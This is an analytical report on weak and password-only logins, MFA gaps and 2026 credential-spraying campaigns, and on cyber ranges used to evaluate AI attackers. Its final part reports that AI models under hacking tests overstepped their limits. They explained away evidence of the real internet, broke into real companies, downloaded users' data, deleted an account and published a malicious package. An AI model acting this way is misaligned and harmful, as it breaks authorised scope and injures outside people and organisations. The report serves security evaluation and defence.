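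Snowflake delayed its deadline for mandatory MFA. In May 2025, Snowflake (2025) said it would enforce MFA for sign-ins through its web interface, Snowsight, but would exempt other routes, such as business reporting tools, until March 2026. By October 2025 the final date for all users was August 2026, and Snowflake then moved it to October 2026. According to *Planejamento para a descontinuidade dos logins com senha de fator único*, a Portuguese edition of its planning guide, Snowflake cited customer feedback about how complicated the earlier schedule was.

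The current schedule also has three phases, set out in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*:

| Period | Who has to use stronger logins |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone who signs in to Snowsight with a password |
| May to July 2026 | New users, both people and programs |
| August to October 2026 | All remaining users, both people and programs |

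The first phase left a large gap because people could still reach Snowflake with only a password by routes other than the web interface, according to *为单因素密码登录的弃用做好计划*, the Chinese edition of Snowflake's guide. A thief could use those routes, so MFA on the web interface did not fully protect an account that accepted the same password elsewhere.

Programs are the hardest part of the change because they cannot use MFA. Snowflake is making them switch from passwords to another method, such as a cryptographic key. Keboola, a company whose data tools run on Snowflake, warned its customers in *Action Required* that older connections would stop working if they still relied on a password. It planned to start its rollout on 7 September 2026. A missed connection could interrupt a customer's daily reports or billing, which helps explain the delays.

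In February 2026 Snowflake introduced a tool that finds users who do not meet the new rules and lets customers extend their deadlines, according to its *Feb 12, 2026* (2026). A month later, the company still said in *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) that password-only logins "may be appropriate for certain use cases".

Snowflake was still in the last phase of making MFA mandatory in September 2026, when Krebs on Security wrote that it was already mandatory on all accounts. Snowflake does not appear to have announced since then that the phase is complete. Even the completed rule will not cover trial accounts or the reader accounts that customers use to share data with outsiders who have no Snowflake account.

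## Automated campaigns against password-only logins in 2026

In early 2026, a criminal using commercial AI tools got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. In June, an attacker made more than 81 million login attempts against customers of one security firm and got into 78 accounts. The 2026 attackers seem to have broken into whichever organisations they could, whereas Midnight Blizzard, which also got into Microsoft's test account by guessing, wanted one company's email.

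### More than 600 firewalls in 39 days

The American company Fortinet makes FortiGate firewalls, which filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet and often also serve as its VPN. Administrators change a firewall's settings through a management page with its own login. Only people inside the organisation, or at a few approved addresses, should be able to reach that page. The victims had left theirs open to the internet, with a weak password and no MFA.

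The main account of the campaign is AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, by threat researchers at Amazon, AWS's parent company. They found a publicly readable server where the attacker had left attack plans, victims' settings and source code. This evidence is unusually good because it includes the attacker's own notes on what failed.

Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker searched the internet for FortiGate management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the FortiGate software. AWS did not report the total number of login attempts, so the success rate per attempt can't be calculated from its figures.

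After logging in, the attacker downloaded the firewall's configuration file, which contained administrators' passwords, a description of the network behind the firewall, and VPN users' passwords in a form the attacker could recover. The attacker could then sign in to the VPN as an employee. One weak administrator password could expose many VPN passwords, including strong ones.

In the intrusions that AWS confirmed, the attacker copied every credential in the victim's Active Directory. In at least one organisation, the password for the most powerful administrator account was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting a network.

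The campaign averaged about 15 devices a day. The number of organisations affected could be lower than the 600 devices, because some of the firewalls appeared to belong to the same organisation. It could also be higher, because others appeared to belong to companies that run IT for several clients, and a single firewall may have protected many of them.

CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes a log from the same server, which shows that the attacker's software had processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. For each target, the software started with a FortiGate configuration file and tried to connect to the VPN. The attacker may therefore have held files from many more than 600 firewalls, though some could have been obtained from other thieves.

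### What AI contributed

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and suggest commands. AWS did not name the services, but CyberInsider identified DeepSeek and Claude. The plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. In one case the attacker gave an AI service a victim's full network layout and working credentials, and asked how to reach more systems. A criminal directed the AI in this campaign, unlike in the 2026 tests during which AI models entered real companies' systems.

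The attacker had a lot of software, but it was poorly written. AWS recognised it as AI-generated by its comments, which only repeated function names, and by the elaborate formatting around fragile code. The programs did what this attacker needed but failed on unusual inputs. *CyberStrikeAI uses artificial intelligence to launch automated attacks against Fortinet systems*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), links attacks on FortiGates in the same months to a platform that combines ordinary hacking tools with AI models.

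AWS judged that an operation of this size would once have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the whole toolkit but less so for the logins, because a simple script can try common passwords on thousands of login pages, and criminals used such scripts long before language models existed. AI probably helped more after the login, when one person or a very small group had to understand hundreds of unfamiliar networks.

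### What happened at better-defended networks

The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, attempts repeatedly failed because victims had patched their software or closed the necessary ports, or because a known flaw did not affect the version in use. In a final assessment of one victim, the attacker described its main systems as "well-protected". When a network differed from the AI's plan, the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or find another approach, and moved on to an easier target.

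These limits reflect one attacker's skills and the AI models available in early 2026. The model that AISI tested in April could take over a whole simulated corporate network, so a similar attacker with newer tools might get further after logging in. But even with a much better model, an attacker would still need a way past a login that requires a code.

Moving on also took the attacker very little effort. In a test on a single hardened network, this attacker would probably have failed, and the testers would have learned nothing about the hundreds of firewalls that the same methods opened elsewhere.

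### The 81 million login attempts of June 2026

Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* covers a campaign against Microsoft accounts from 12 to 26 June. Huntress sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in making the danger look serious. Unlike most breach reports, though, this one counts failed logins as well as successful ones.

The attacker appeared to be using usernames and passwords from old breaches that the owners had never changed, and seemed to choose targets by whose passwords had leaked, regardless of industry. On most days up to 21 June, the attacker got into two to four accounts. On 22 June the number jumped to 30, at 23 businesses. Over the two weeks, the attacker got into 78 accounts at 64 organisations.

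Lockout rules were little help because the attacker had a huge range of internet addresses and could switch to a new one after each attempt. After Huntress complained, the company connecting those addresses to the internet suspended the customer. The attacks soon resumed through a second provider, and the attacker had already tried 87% of the accounts targeted there. By mid-July a third provider was carrying about 1.5 million attempts a day from roughly 12,800 addresses.

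The number of failed logins was also a poor guide to which customers were in danger. The most heavily targeted customers were the least compromised, so Huntress advises defenders not to use failed logins to set priorities. Thousands of failures at one company may just mean that the attacker has a long list of wrong passwords.

The attacker did nothing visible with the accounts after logging in. A Huntress product manager guessed that the attacker was checking which passwords worked in order to sell them, according to *Twist the Nozzle on Password Spraying*, the firm's summary of a broadcast about the campaign. That would fit the trade in access described earlier, but nobody has confirmed it.

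### MFA that is switched on but does not cover every way in

Huntress examined the MFA settings of the 23 businesses hit on 22 June. Eight had no MFA policy. The other 15 had one, but the attacker still got in with only a password.

The attacker used an older sign-in route in which a program sends the username and password directly and receives a token that works much like a session cookie. The route has no step for entering a code or approving a prompt, so the login fails if the organisation's rules require MFA on this route, and otherwise needs only the username and password.

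Microsoft lets organisations decide when to require MFA through "conditional access policies", which consider who is signing in, from where, on what device and to which application. A simplified version of such a rule is

MFA required = user covered *and* application covered *and* sign-in route covered *and* location not trusted *and* rule enforced

If any of these conditions is false, the password alone is enough to log in. Medibank's VPN was open because a setting used "or" where it should have used "and". Here "and" is the problem, because each added condition creates another way for a login to fall outside the rule.

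Huntress found several such gaps, and its later summary adds that a third of the 15 businesses had limited MFA to certain users. If no business had more than one gap, the 23 divide as follows:

| State of MFA | Businesses |
|---|---|
| No MFA policy | 8 |
| Required only for certain users, such as administrators | 5 |
| Set up in a trial mode that records logins but does not block them | 2 |
| Other gaps, mainly MFA only for certain applications or only from untrusted locations | 8 |

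Each of these settings can look reasonable to the person choosing it. Administrators' accounts are the most powerful, so a company may protect them first and postpone the rest. But an ordinary account can be enough to start an intrusion, as the support employee's account allegedly was at Change Healthcare. Trial mode lets administrators see whom a rule would affect before they enforce it, but the rule doesn't protect any accounts if they forget to turn on enforcement.

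Some businesses required MFA only for specific services, such as Microsoft's administration pages, and the attacker signed in through an application the rule did not cover. Snowflake's customers had a similar gap when MFA was compulsory on the web interface but optional elsewhere.

Several businesses did not require MFA for logins from locations they trusted. Such exemptions depend on estimating a user's location from an IP address, which is often unreliable. One geolocation service placed most of the attacker's addresses in China, while another placed some in Nebraska, so a rule that trusted American addresses could let the attacker through.

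The simplest remedy, which Huntress recommends, is to require MFA for every user, application and type of sign-in. But according to Huntress, dozens of people watching the broadcast complained that it was hard to adjust these policies without blocking legitimate users. Some victims had a policy that was supposed to block this route.

Attackers can also get around MFA by resetting the second factor. On some versions of SonicWall's VPN software, anyone with a valid password could replace the account's second factor without having the old one, according to *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, by the security firm Cynet. A stolen password was therefore enough to get into an account even if it had MFA turned on.

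It would be wrong to conclude that MFA fails about two-thirds of the time because 15 of the 23 victims had it. As with the Snowflake victims, the sample leaves out everyone whose MFA kept the attacker out. Suppose that the attacker had targeted 10,000 businesses and 9,500 of them had an MFA policy. The share broken into on 22 June would be

with a policy: 15 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 0.16%

without one: 8 ÷ 500 = 1.6%

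Businesses without MFA would then have been ten times as likely to suffer a break-in, even though they made up a minority of the victims. The 10,000 and 9,500 are invented, and MFA's advantage would be smaller if fewer businesses had it. The 23 also may not be representative of all 64 victims.

Still, a yes-or-no survey of MFA use would probably have classified 15 of these 23 businesses as safe, as it would have Colonial.

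### Why one success in a million attempts can pay

The attacker's success rate was tiny:

81,000,000 attempts ÷ 78 accounts ≈ 1.04 million attempts per account

The attacker's software made 60 to 70 login attempts a second and got into about five accounts a day. At the same success rate per attempt, a person typing one password every ten seconds would need about 120 days without sleep to get into one account.

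Whether this pays depends on the value of an account and the cost of an attempt:

expected profit per attempt = chance of success × value of a success − cost of an attempt

Verizon found access brokers offering entry through an ordinary account for about $700. At that price, the 78 accounts would bring in $54,600, or about $670 per million attempts. The attacker would profit if a million attempts cost less than that, which seems likely when the main expenses are a few servers, some internet addresses and a list of leaked passwords. The estimate is rough because brokers do not sell everything they offer, and a Microsoft account may be worth less than access to a company's network.

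The success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how many organisations are exposed. If an attacker needs 1,000 guesses to get into each account, the rate is only 0.1%, even though the attacker gets into every account tried. The rate also depends heavily on the quality of the password list.

A much larger FortiGate campaign, which researchers called FortiBleed, had a far higher rate. Recorded Future's *FortiBleed Campaign Exposes Credentials for 73,932 FortiGate Systems* (2026) gives about 1.16 billion attempts against 320,777 devices, and a database of credentials for 73,932. CISA (2026) used a similar figure of about 74,000 devices, while SOCRadar's *FortiBleed*, from a security firm that examined the attackers' servers, counted 86,644. Taking the lowest of these figures gives

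1,160,000,000 ÷ 73,932 ≈ 15,700 attempts per device

That is about 66 times the success rate of the June campaign against Microsoft accounts, but the attackers did not get all of the credentials by guessing. They also collected passwords from traffic passing through firewalls they had already entered, and cracked stolen hashes on their own computers. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices ("FortiBleed")* (2026) attributes the database to login attempts with guessed and leaked passwords, but researchers cited by Recorded Future thought it had probably come from exported configuration files. Even if guessing accounted for only a tenth of the devices, the attackers would have needed about 157,000 attempts per device, still far fewer than a million.

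Fortinet attributed the attacks to credentials from earlier incidents and to password guessing against devices with weak passwords and no MFA, according to CERT.at (2026), Austria's national computer emergency team. SOCRadar found many generic administrator names and built-in system accounts in the database, which suggests that many owners had never changed the factory defaults.

The database covers the equivalent of 23% of the devices targeted, compared with the 1.7% of Snowflake's customers that one group may have broken into. The 23% figure concerns one product, on devices reachable from the internet, and includes credentials that the attackers stole by other means, so it does not measure how common password-only logins are among organisations in general.

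SOCRadar attributes FortiBleed to the Lynx/INC ransomware group and reports that one of the group's partners used AI agents to do research and to write programs that checked credentials. The security firm Trend Micro reports that the campaign led to at least 12 ransomware attacks. If just one of those victims had paid $1 million, the group would have earned about $860 for every million attempts on the firewalls, not counting any sales of access to the others.

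### The Akira intrusion of August 2026

A login can also lead to extortion within hours. On 4 August 2026, an attacker working with the ransomware group Akira began trying passwords on a company's SonicWall VPN and got into an account without MFA about seven minutes later, according to Huntress' *Akira Hits Safe Mode*. The attacker copied shared files and credentials, then launched ransomware, which ran out of memory and encrypted nothing. The attacker could still threaten to publish the stolen files, as SiliconANGLE's *First Akira Safe Mode attack disables endpoint detection and response* (2026) pointed out.

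## How networks built to test AI attackers treat the point of entry

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over the simulated company in The Last Ones, an AISI range where the attacker starts with access to the network. Other designers start the attacker outside the network, where the way in is usually a software flaw and only occasionally a password.

Two public collections of networks show how these choices vary. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces MHBench, a set of ten networks, two of them based on real breaches. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026) later added AI defenders to some MHBench networks and to two networks from a commercial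 supplier.

| Range | Where the attacker starts | Login defences | Active defenders | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | With access to the network | AISI's evaluation does not mention MFA | None | Taking data from a protected database, with credit for each of 32 steps |
| AgentCyberRange | Outside, at exposed services | No mention of MFA; some defenders react to failed logins | In some networks | Leaving a marker file on each machine |
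| MHBench, Equifax network | Outside, at two web servers | No mention of MFA | None | Copying data from 48 databases |
| MHBench, Colonial network | On a random office machine | No mention of MFA | None | Reaching machines that control equipment |
| Two commercial networks | Outside, at public-facing servers | Strong passwords and rate limits in one; no mention of MFA | AI defenders in some runs | Full control of each machine |

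### The Last Ones

The attacker's goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the skills this takes, including scouting the network, exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, moving laterally between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The security company SpecterOps helped design and build AISI's ranges, according to a thank-you from AISI on SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

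The model has a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. AISI limits how many tokens the model can use in each attempt. A token is a fragment of text, typically about three-quarters of an English word.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
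| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 100 million | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Up to 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Up to 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

The 10-million-token results come from Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, who tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six steps, so doubling the budget would add about

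(16 − 9.8) × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 1.9 steps

An attacker needs no extra skill to get this improvement, only the money for more tokens.

The average number of steps completed is a rough measure of progress because the later steps are harder. The best run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, which the researchers estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. By that estimate, an expert would average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes on each of the last ten. In its April evaluation, AISI put the whole range at 20 hours but did not explain the difference.

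The average for Mythos Preview also hides a split. If three of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18 steps

That is only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview either got through the hard part and finished, or usually stopped not far past where Opus 4.6 did.

*New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency*, published by The Decoder, reports the later version's six completions. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better at this range. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead by luck about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The April version had got stuck in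 the office part of that network before reaching the industrial equipment.

AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks because its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software and don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alert. AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the conclusion holds for well-defended systems.

AISI does not mention MFA when it lists the defences missing from the range. The range's designers may have put MFA on some internal logins, or may have thought it irrelevant once the attacker was inside. Outsiders can't easily check, because the range is not open source. The attack involves stealing credentials, so at least some systems must accept stolen ones, but these could be cryptographic keys or session cookies rather than passwords.

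### AgentCyberRange

In AgentCyberRange, the attacking model starts outside the network with only the addresses of a few exposed services, some of which are decoys. It has to find a service it can break into, take over the machine behind it and use that machine to reach the next part of the network. Most machines offer no way forward, and in a typical network only about six of 20 are on the intended route.

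The attacker usually gets in by exploiting a software flaw, but in one of the eight networks the attacker guesses a weak password for Halo, a website-publishing tool, then uploads a malicious plug-in to run commands on the server. The Halo login requires only a password, much like the firewall management pages that a criminal opened with common passwords in early 2026. Liu and colleagues also built a separate test of 110 web application flaws, six of which are weak credentials.

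Passwords matter inside the networks too. In one run, GPT-5.5 found an administrator's credentials in a database on the first machine it took over. No second factor stopped it from using them to log in to a website's control panel in the next part of the network.

Some of the networks have a simulated defender, an AI agent that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or noisy scanning. This could work somewhat like a lockout rule against an attacker who guesses passwords. It would not have reacted to the login in the Colonial or Change Healthcare attacks, because the intruder already had the right password.

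To score, the model must leave a marker file on each machine it takes over, in a protected folder if the task requires administrator rights. It has two hours and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks, averaging 31.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 15.0%. The Opus figure excludes 12 attempts that ended when the model refused to attack. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a map of the network and details of its weaknesses, its score rose to 46.3%.

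One of the failures resembles a step in the Medibank case, where the intruder allegedly learned about the customer database from the staff's Confluence site. An AgentCyberRange network also has a Confluence site, which contains credentials for the company's code store. Human intruders often read through such documentation, but the models, after breaking into the server, did not search the site properly and so missed the rest of the route. None of the six models solved that task without hints.

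The researchers did not test phishing, other ways of deceiving staff, attacks on Windows domains or abuse of cloud permissions. They also do not describe starting the attacker with a stolen password. The networks therefore cover break-ins through exposed software better than they cover the methods used against Snowflake's customers or Change Healthcare.

### MHBench and the breaches it copies

Two of the ten MHBench networks are each based on a real breach. The other eight use general layouts, such as a chain in which each machine holds the credentials for another.

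MHBench's Equifax network is the closer copy. In 2017, intruders broke into the credit agency through a flaw in Apache Struts, software for running web applications, and then found a file with unencrypted credentials for 48 databases. The MHBench network has the same flaw and a similar file. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on the web server without logging in, so MFA for staff would not have blocked that first step, and leaving it out there makes the network only slightly less realistic. MFA might have helped at the databases, but programs often have to connect to a database without a person present.

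In the test network modeled on Colonial Pipeline, the attacker starts in control of a randomly chosen office machine instead of logging in through the old VPN. Singer and colleagues cite Colonial as an example of attackers exploiting weak passwords, but according to the testimony to Congress, the password was complex, and the weakness was that the VPN required nothing else.

The model's goal is to reach machines that control physical equipment. The intruders at Colonial probably never did this, since investigators found no evidence that they had entered the control network. The simulation also leaves out the step that made the breach possible, and it has no Windows machines, which are common in company offices.

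Starting the attacker on an office machine is a fair substitute for having it enter through Colonial's forgotten VPN if it already has the password, because signing in would take one attempt. The VPN that Colonial's staff normally used had MFA, so a test that starts past that login leaves out a much harder step.

In the original tests, models from 2024 and early 2025 did badly on their own. The best result in any of the ten networks was 11 of 25 files. The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, software that turns a general instruction such as "scan this network" into working commands. With it, models achieved at least part of the goal in nine networks. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, reached every target in the Colonial network in all five attempts. Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers, reports in its summary *Cyber toolkits* that five of the six models tested had at least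 partial success there.

These results suggest that an intruder with a foothold in such a network could get far with a small model and the right tools.

### The same networks with and without defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack four networks, first undefended and then with another AI defending them. In the two MHBench networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags. In the two commercial networks, the researchers counted the machines it controlled.

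| Network | No defender | AI defending one machine | AI defending the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Equifax copy, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench company, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Commercial company network | 11 machines | – | 6 machines |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines | – | 0 machines |

Opus 4.6 was the defender in the whole-network results. Protecting one machine achieved little because the attacker could usually use a similar one instead. In the small copy of Equifax's network, Opus 4.6 secured one of the two web servers within five minutes, but the attacker got in through the other.

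The drop to zero on MHBench is less impressive than it looks because the defenders in the larger network set firewalls to reject connections by default, which made every server unreachable. A real company that did this to its public web servers would also shut out its customers.

The comparison in the last row is uneven too. With no defender, the attacker captured 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions. The researchers stopped the defended run after less than seven hours, when it was no longer making progress. The first undefended session lasted just over four hours and captured three machines. The defender also had a 30-minute head start, a full map and administrator passwords. The researchers acknowledge that results vary between runs and that their attacker was noisy, which probably made the defenders look better at detection. Some of the researchers work for companies with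 a commercial interest in the method.

Even so, the defended company network shows how an attack can survive a competent response. The defender changed every password in the company's main login system but forgot the default passwords on two monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to one of these tools, found the defender's commands in its logs, and read an administrator's new password in them. It then took over the login system. The defence still tripled the time the attack took, from about four hours to twelve.

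A second factor on the monitoring tool might have stopped that attack. When the same network was attacked without defenses in place, every move between machines relied on default, reused or discovered credentials, and the attack used no software flaws. In the 30-machine MHBench network, the attacker guessed the administrator password "ubuntu", which worked on 20 machines.

One run does provide some evidence about login defences. The researchers repeated the test on the healthcare and government network with a weaker AI defender, which put its firewall rules on its own machine by mistake. The attacker still captured nothing in more than four and a half hours. The researchers mainly credit existing protections, including strong passwords and a program that limits repeated login attempts. If the same protections were present in the undefended sessions, they can only have delayed the attacker,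 because in those sessions it eventually cracked a shared administrator password that opened six machines.

The experiment varies the defenders but not MFA. A defending AI can change passwords, block addresses and close services all at once, so the results cannot show how much any one login defence helps. None of the papers discussed here reports a test that varies MFA alone.

Such a test would be simple to design. Researchers could give a model a working password for a remote-access portal and run the same network twice, with and without MFA on the portal. The run with MFA would be useful for showing what the model does when the password alone is not enough. It might give up, find another exposed service, or find a sign-in route that the MFA rule did not cover, as the attacker did in June 2026.

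The main drawback would be the number of attempts needed. If a model succeeded in 30% of attempts without MFA and 10% with it, researchers would need about 60 attempts on each version to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. AISI's April evaluation used ten attempts for Mythos Preview.

### Why designers start past the login

Designers mostly give reasons for where the attacker starts, and seldom mention MFA. When asked about tricking users into giving up their credentials, Ghanem gave AISI's reason, which is that attackers have many ways to get initial access. He also said that AISI's cyber team now does less research on targeted phishing, because he thinks the danger is already generally well evidenced. A test that begins after a successful phish therefore skips a step that the team already thinks works.

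This reasoning is sound for a password-only login but weaker for one with MFA, because evidence that people give away passwords does not show how often an AI could also get a code or an approval from them.

Singer and colleagues reason similarly, treating the attacker's initial foothold as a stand-in for entry through weak passwords and phishing. Security testers have long started human attackers inside the network, a method called "assumed breach". Happe and Cito (2025) used it in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* to test whether AI could take over accounts in a simulated Windows company network.

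Starting inside also saves a great deal of computing. Suppose that a model gets past an outer login once in 100 attempts. In ten attempts, the chance that it gets past even once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If an AI attacker failed to get into the test network, the researchers would probably learn nothing about what it can do once inside, which is the question they set out to answer. Starting the attacker inside avoids this problem, but somebody still has to measure how well it can break in.

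An attacker may also start with access that someone else has obtained. Criminals can buy it from brokers, and RAND observed one AI model using another model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved time and money.

Simulated networks usually have no staff for an attacker to deceive, which makes MFA awkward to include. Ghanem said AISI did not evaluate whether a model could exploit users inside the network. Without anyone to trick, most attempts end at a properly configured MFA login unless the designer provides another way around it. Simulating believable employees would be a substantial project.

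Networks with realistic defences are expensive partly because, according to Ghanem, the people who know how to build them are mostly busy protecting real networks. Many existing ranges were designed to train people and often concentrate on one weakness at a time.

Ghanem wanted the tests to include defences, and said in February 2025 that a model's ability to avoid detection was "probably the first thing that I want to check". More than a year later, AISI's ranges still did not penalise models for setting off alerts. In its April 2026 evaluation, the institute said that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models, and that it would build hardened ones with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. It did not say whether logins on these ranges would require MFA.

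## AI models that entered real companies during tests, 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into real organisations unrelated to the tests. Nobody planned this, but it allowed a comparison that no cyber range can offer, because models working on a simulated target went on to attack real ones, whose owners had set up their logins and websites for everyday use.

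The best-documented cases are four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real systems during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers.

### How the exercises reached the internet

The instructions for each exercise described a fictional scenario and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. They set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The test environment had a live internet connection, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

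In July, Anthropic thought that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this explanation in September, concluding that the models had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly.

The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. Anthropic later ran the records of three incidents through the filters on its released models, and the filters flagged them within the first 7,000 tokens. An ordinary customer would probably not have got this far with the same instructions.

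The break-ins also depended on what the models were told they could do. Anthropic replayed part of one attack by Claude Opus 4.7, and the model kept interacting with the real company's site in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the instructions prohibited it. A criminal would ignore such a notice, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often a criminal with the same model would get in.

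### From 141,006 runs to four incidents

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six that had entered a total of three organisations. Four of the six attacked the same company. The share of runs is tiny:

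6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004%

Claude's success rate against real companies cannot be calculated from this figure, because most of the runs presumably never left the exercise and Anthropic has not published how many attacked a real system and failed.

The search also missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, a research organisation that it had asked to investigate. One run, from January, contained a fourth break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from testing and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

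METR's investigation was due to last at least eight weeks. In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in research, but it was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The details of how Claude got in therefore still come from Anthropic, which has a reputation to protect.

Models also failed against real targets in a different set of tests. In late July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access during two hacking challenges. In 19 instances across 122 attempts, they took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised, according to the institute's report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to trick people into accepting malicious code, and one of those people publicly warned that the code was malware. AISI said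 the attempts against real people and organisations were unsuccessful.

### The ways in

Anthropic has published more about some of its four incidents than others.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | Published way in |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made the target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Not published for the first machine; a password in a file there gave it administrator access |
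| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Not published in detail |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach the fictional company through a public software registry | Credentials leaked by a security company's scanner |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Credentials on an exposed debug page, and SQL injection |

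In July, Anthropic also gave weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints as examples of weaknesses Claude had exploited, without saying which organisation had which. An unauthenticated endpoint is a server address that answers requests without checking who sent them. A debug page helps developers find faults and may display a program's settings, including its passwords, so the public should not be able to open it. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a website that passes them to its database unchecked. These weaknesses are all basic and well known, and Anthropic said Claude had not needed complex ones.

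Of these methods, only weak passwords are clearly a failure of login defences. MFA for staff doesn't protect an endpoint that has no login or stop SQL injection on a public page. It might have helped with the credentials on the debug page if they were a staff member's username and password, but not if they belonged to a program. Anthropic's September account mentions "access tokens and passwords" in that incident. A token usually works without a fresh login, much like a stolen session cookie.

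Anthropic does not say whether any of the organisations used MFA. If a weak password was enough to open an account, that login evidently required nothing more. But the organisation may have had an MFA policy, as did 15 of the 23 businesses that Huntress examined in June. The models may also have given up on logins with MFA elsewhere, which would not appear in a list of successful break-ins.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's ordinary sign-up checks delayed the model for much of the session. Once the package was online, 15 real systems installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Few other organisations routinely run unknown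 software as soon as it appears, so this case is weak evidence about the average company.

The early Opus 4.6 found an administrator password in a file, and the Equifax intruders found database credentials the same way. Ranges that leave passwords in files for the attacker to find are realistic in this respect.

### The same model against a simulated and a real company

The attack by Opus 4.7 allows the most direct comparison. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a particular user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the application for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched more widely and came across the real company at around action 1,816. By action 1,841 it was downloading the email addresses of all the real company's users.

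The model needed about 25 actions to enter the real company, after 1,800 had failed against the simulated one. Three other runs of the exercise went much the same way. On this evidence, the simulated company was harder to enter than the real one, although the usual complaint is that tests make attacks look too easy.

The two tasks differed, though. The designers of an exercise may make the flag very hard to reach, while at the real company the model could take whatever it found. The company had no flag to find, so the exercise would have scored the run as a failure even though the model had stolen hundreds of people's data and deleted a user's account.

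The four runs also involved only one real company. While inside, the model found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. The company may have been very easy to enter.

The model attacked this company because of its name, not its weak security. A company's name should have little to do with how secure its logins are, so this one is a somewhat fairer sample of real businesses than a company an attacker finds by searching for weak logins. But if the company with that name had been better protected, the attack might have failed and Anthropic might have had no break-in to report.

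The other incidents don't allow that comparison. The early Opus 4.6 and the internal research model both started looking elsewhere because they had lost contact with their targets, regardless of how hard the exercise was. Mythos 5 was still trying to reach the fictional company when it broke into the real one.

All of these models also had plenty of time. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas AgentCyberRange, for example, stops a model after two hours.

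### About 9,000 targets and one company

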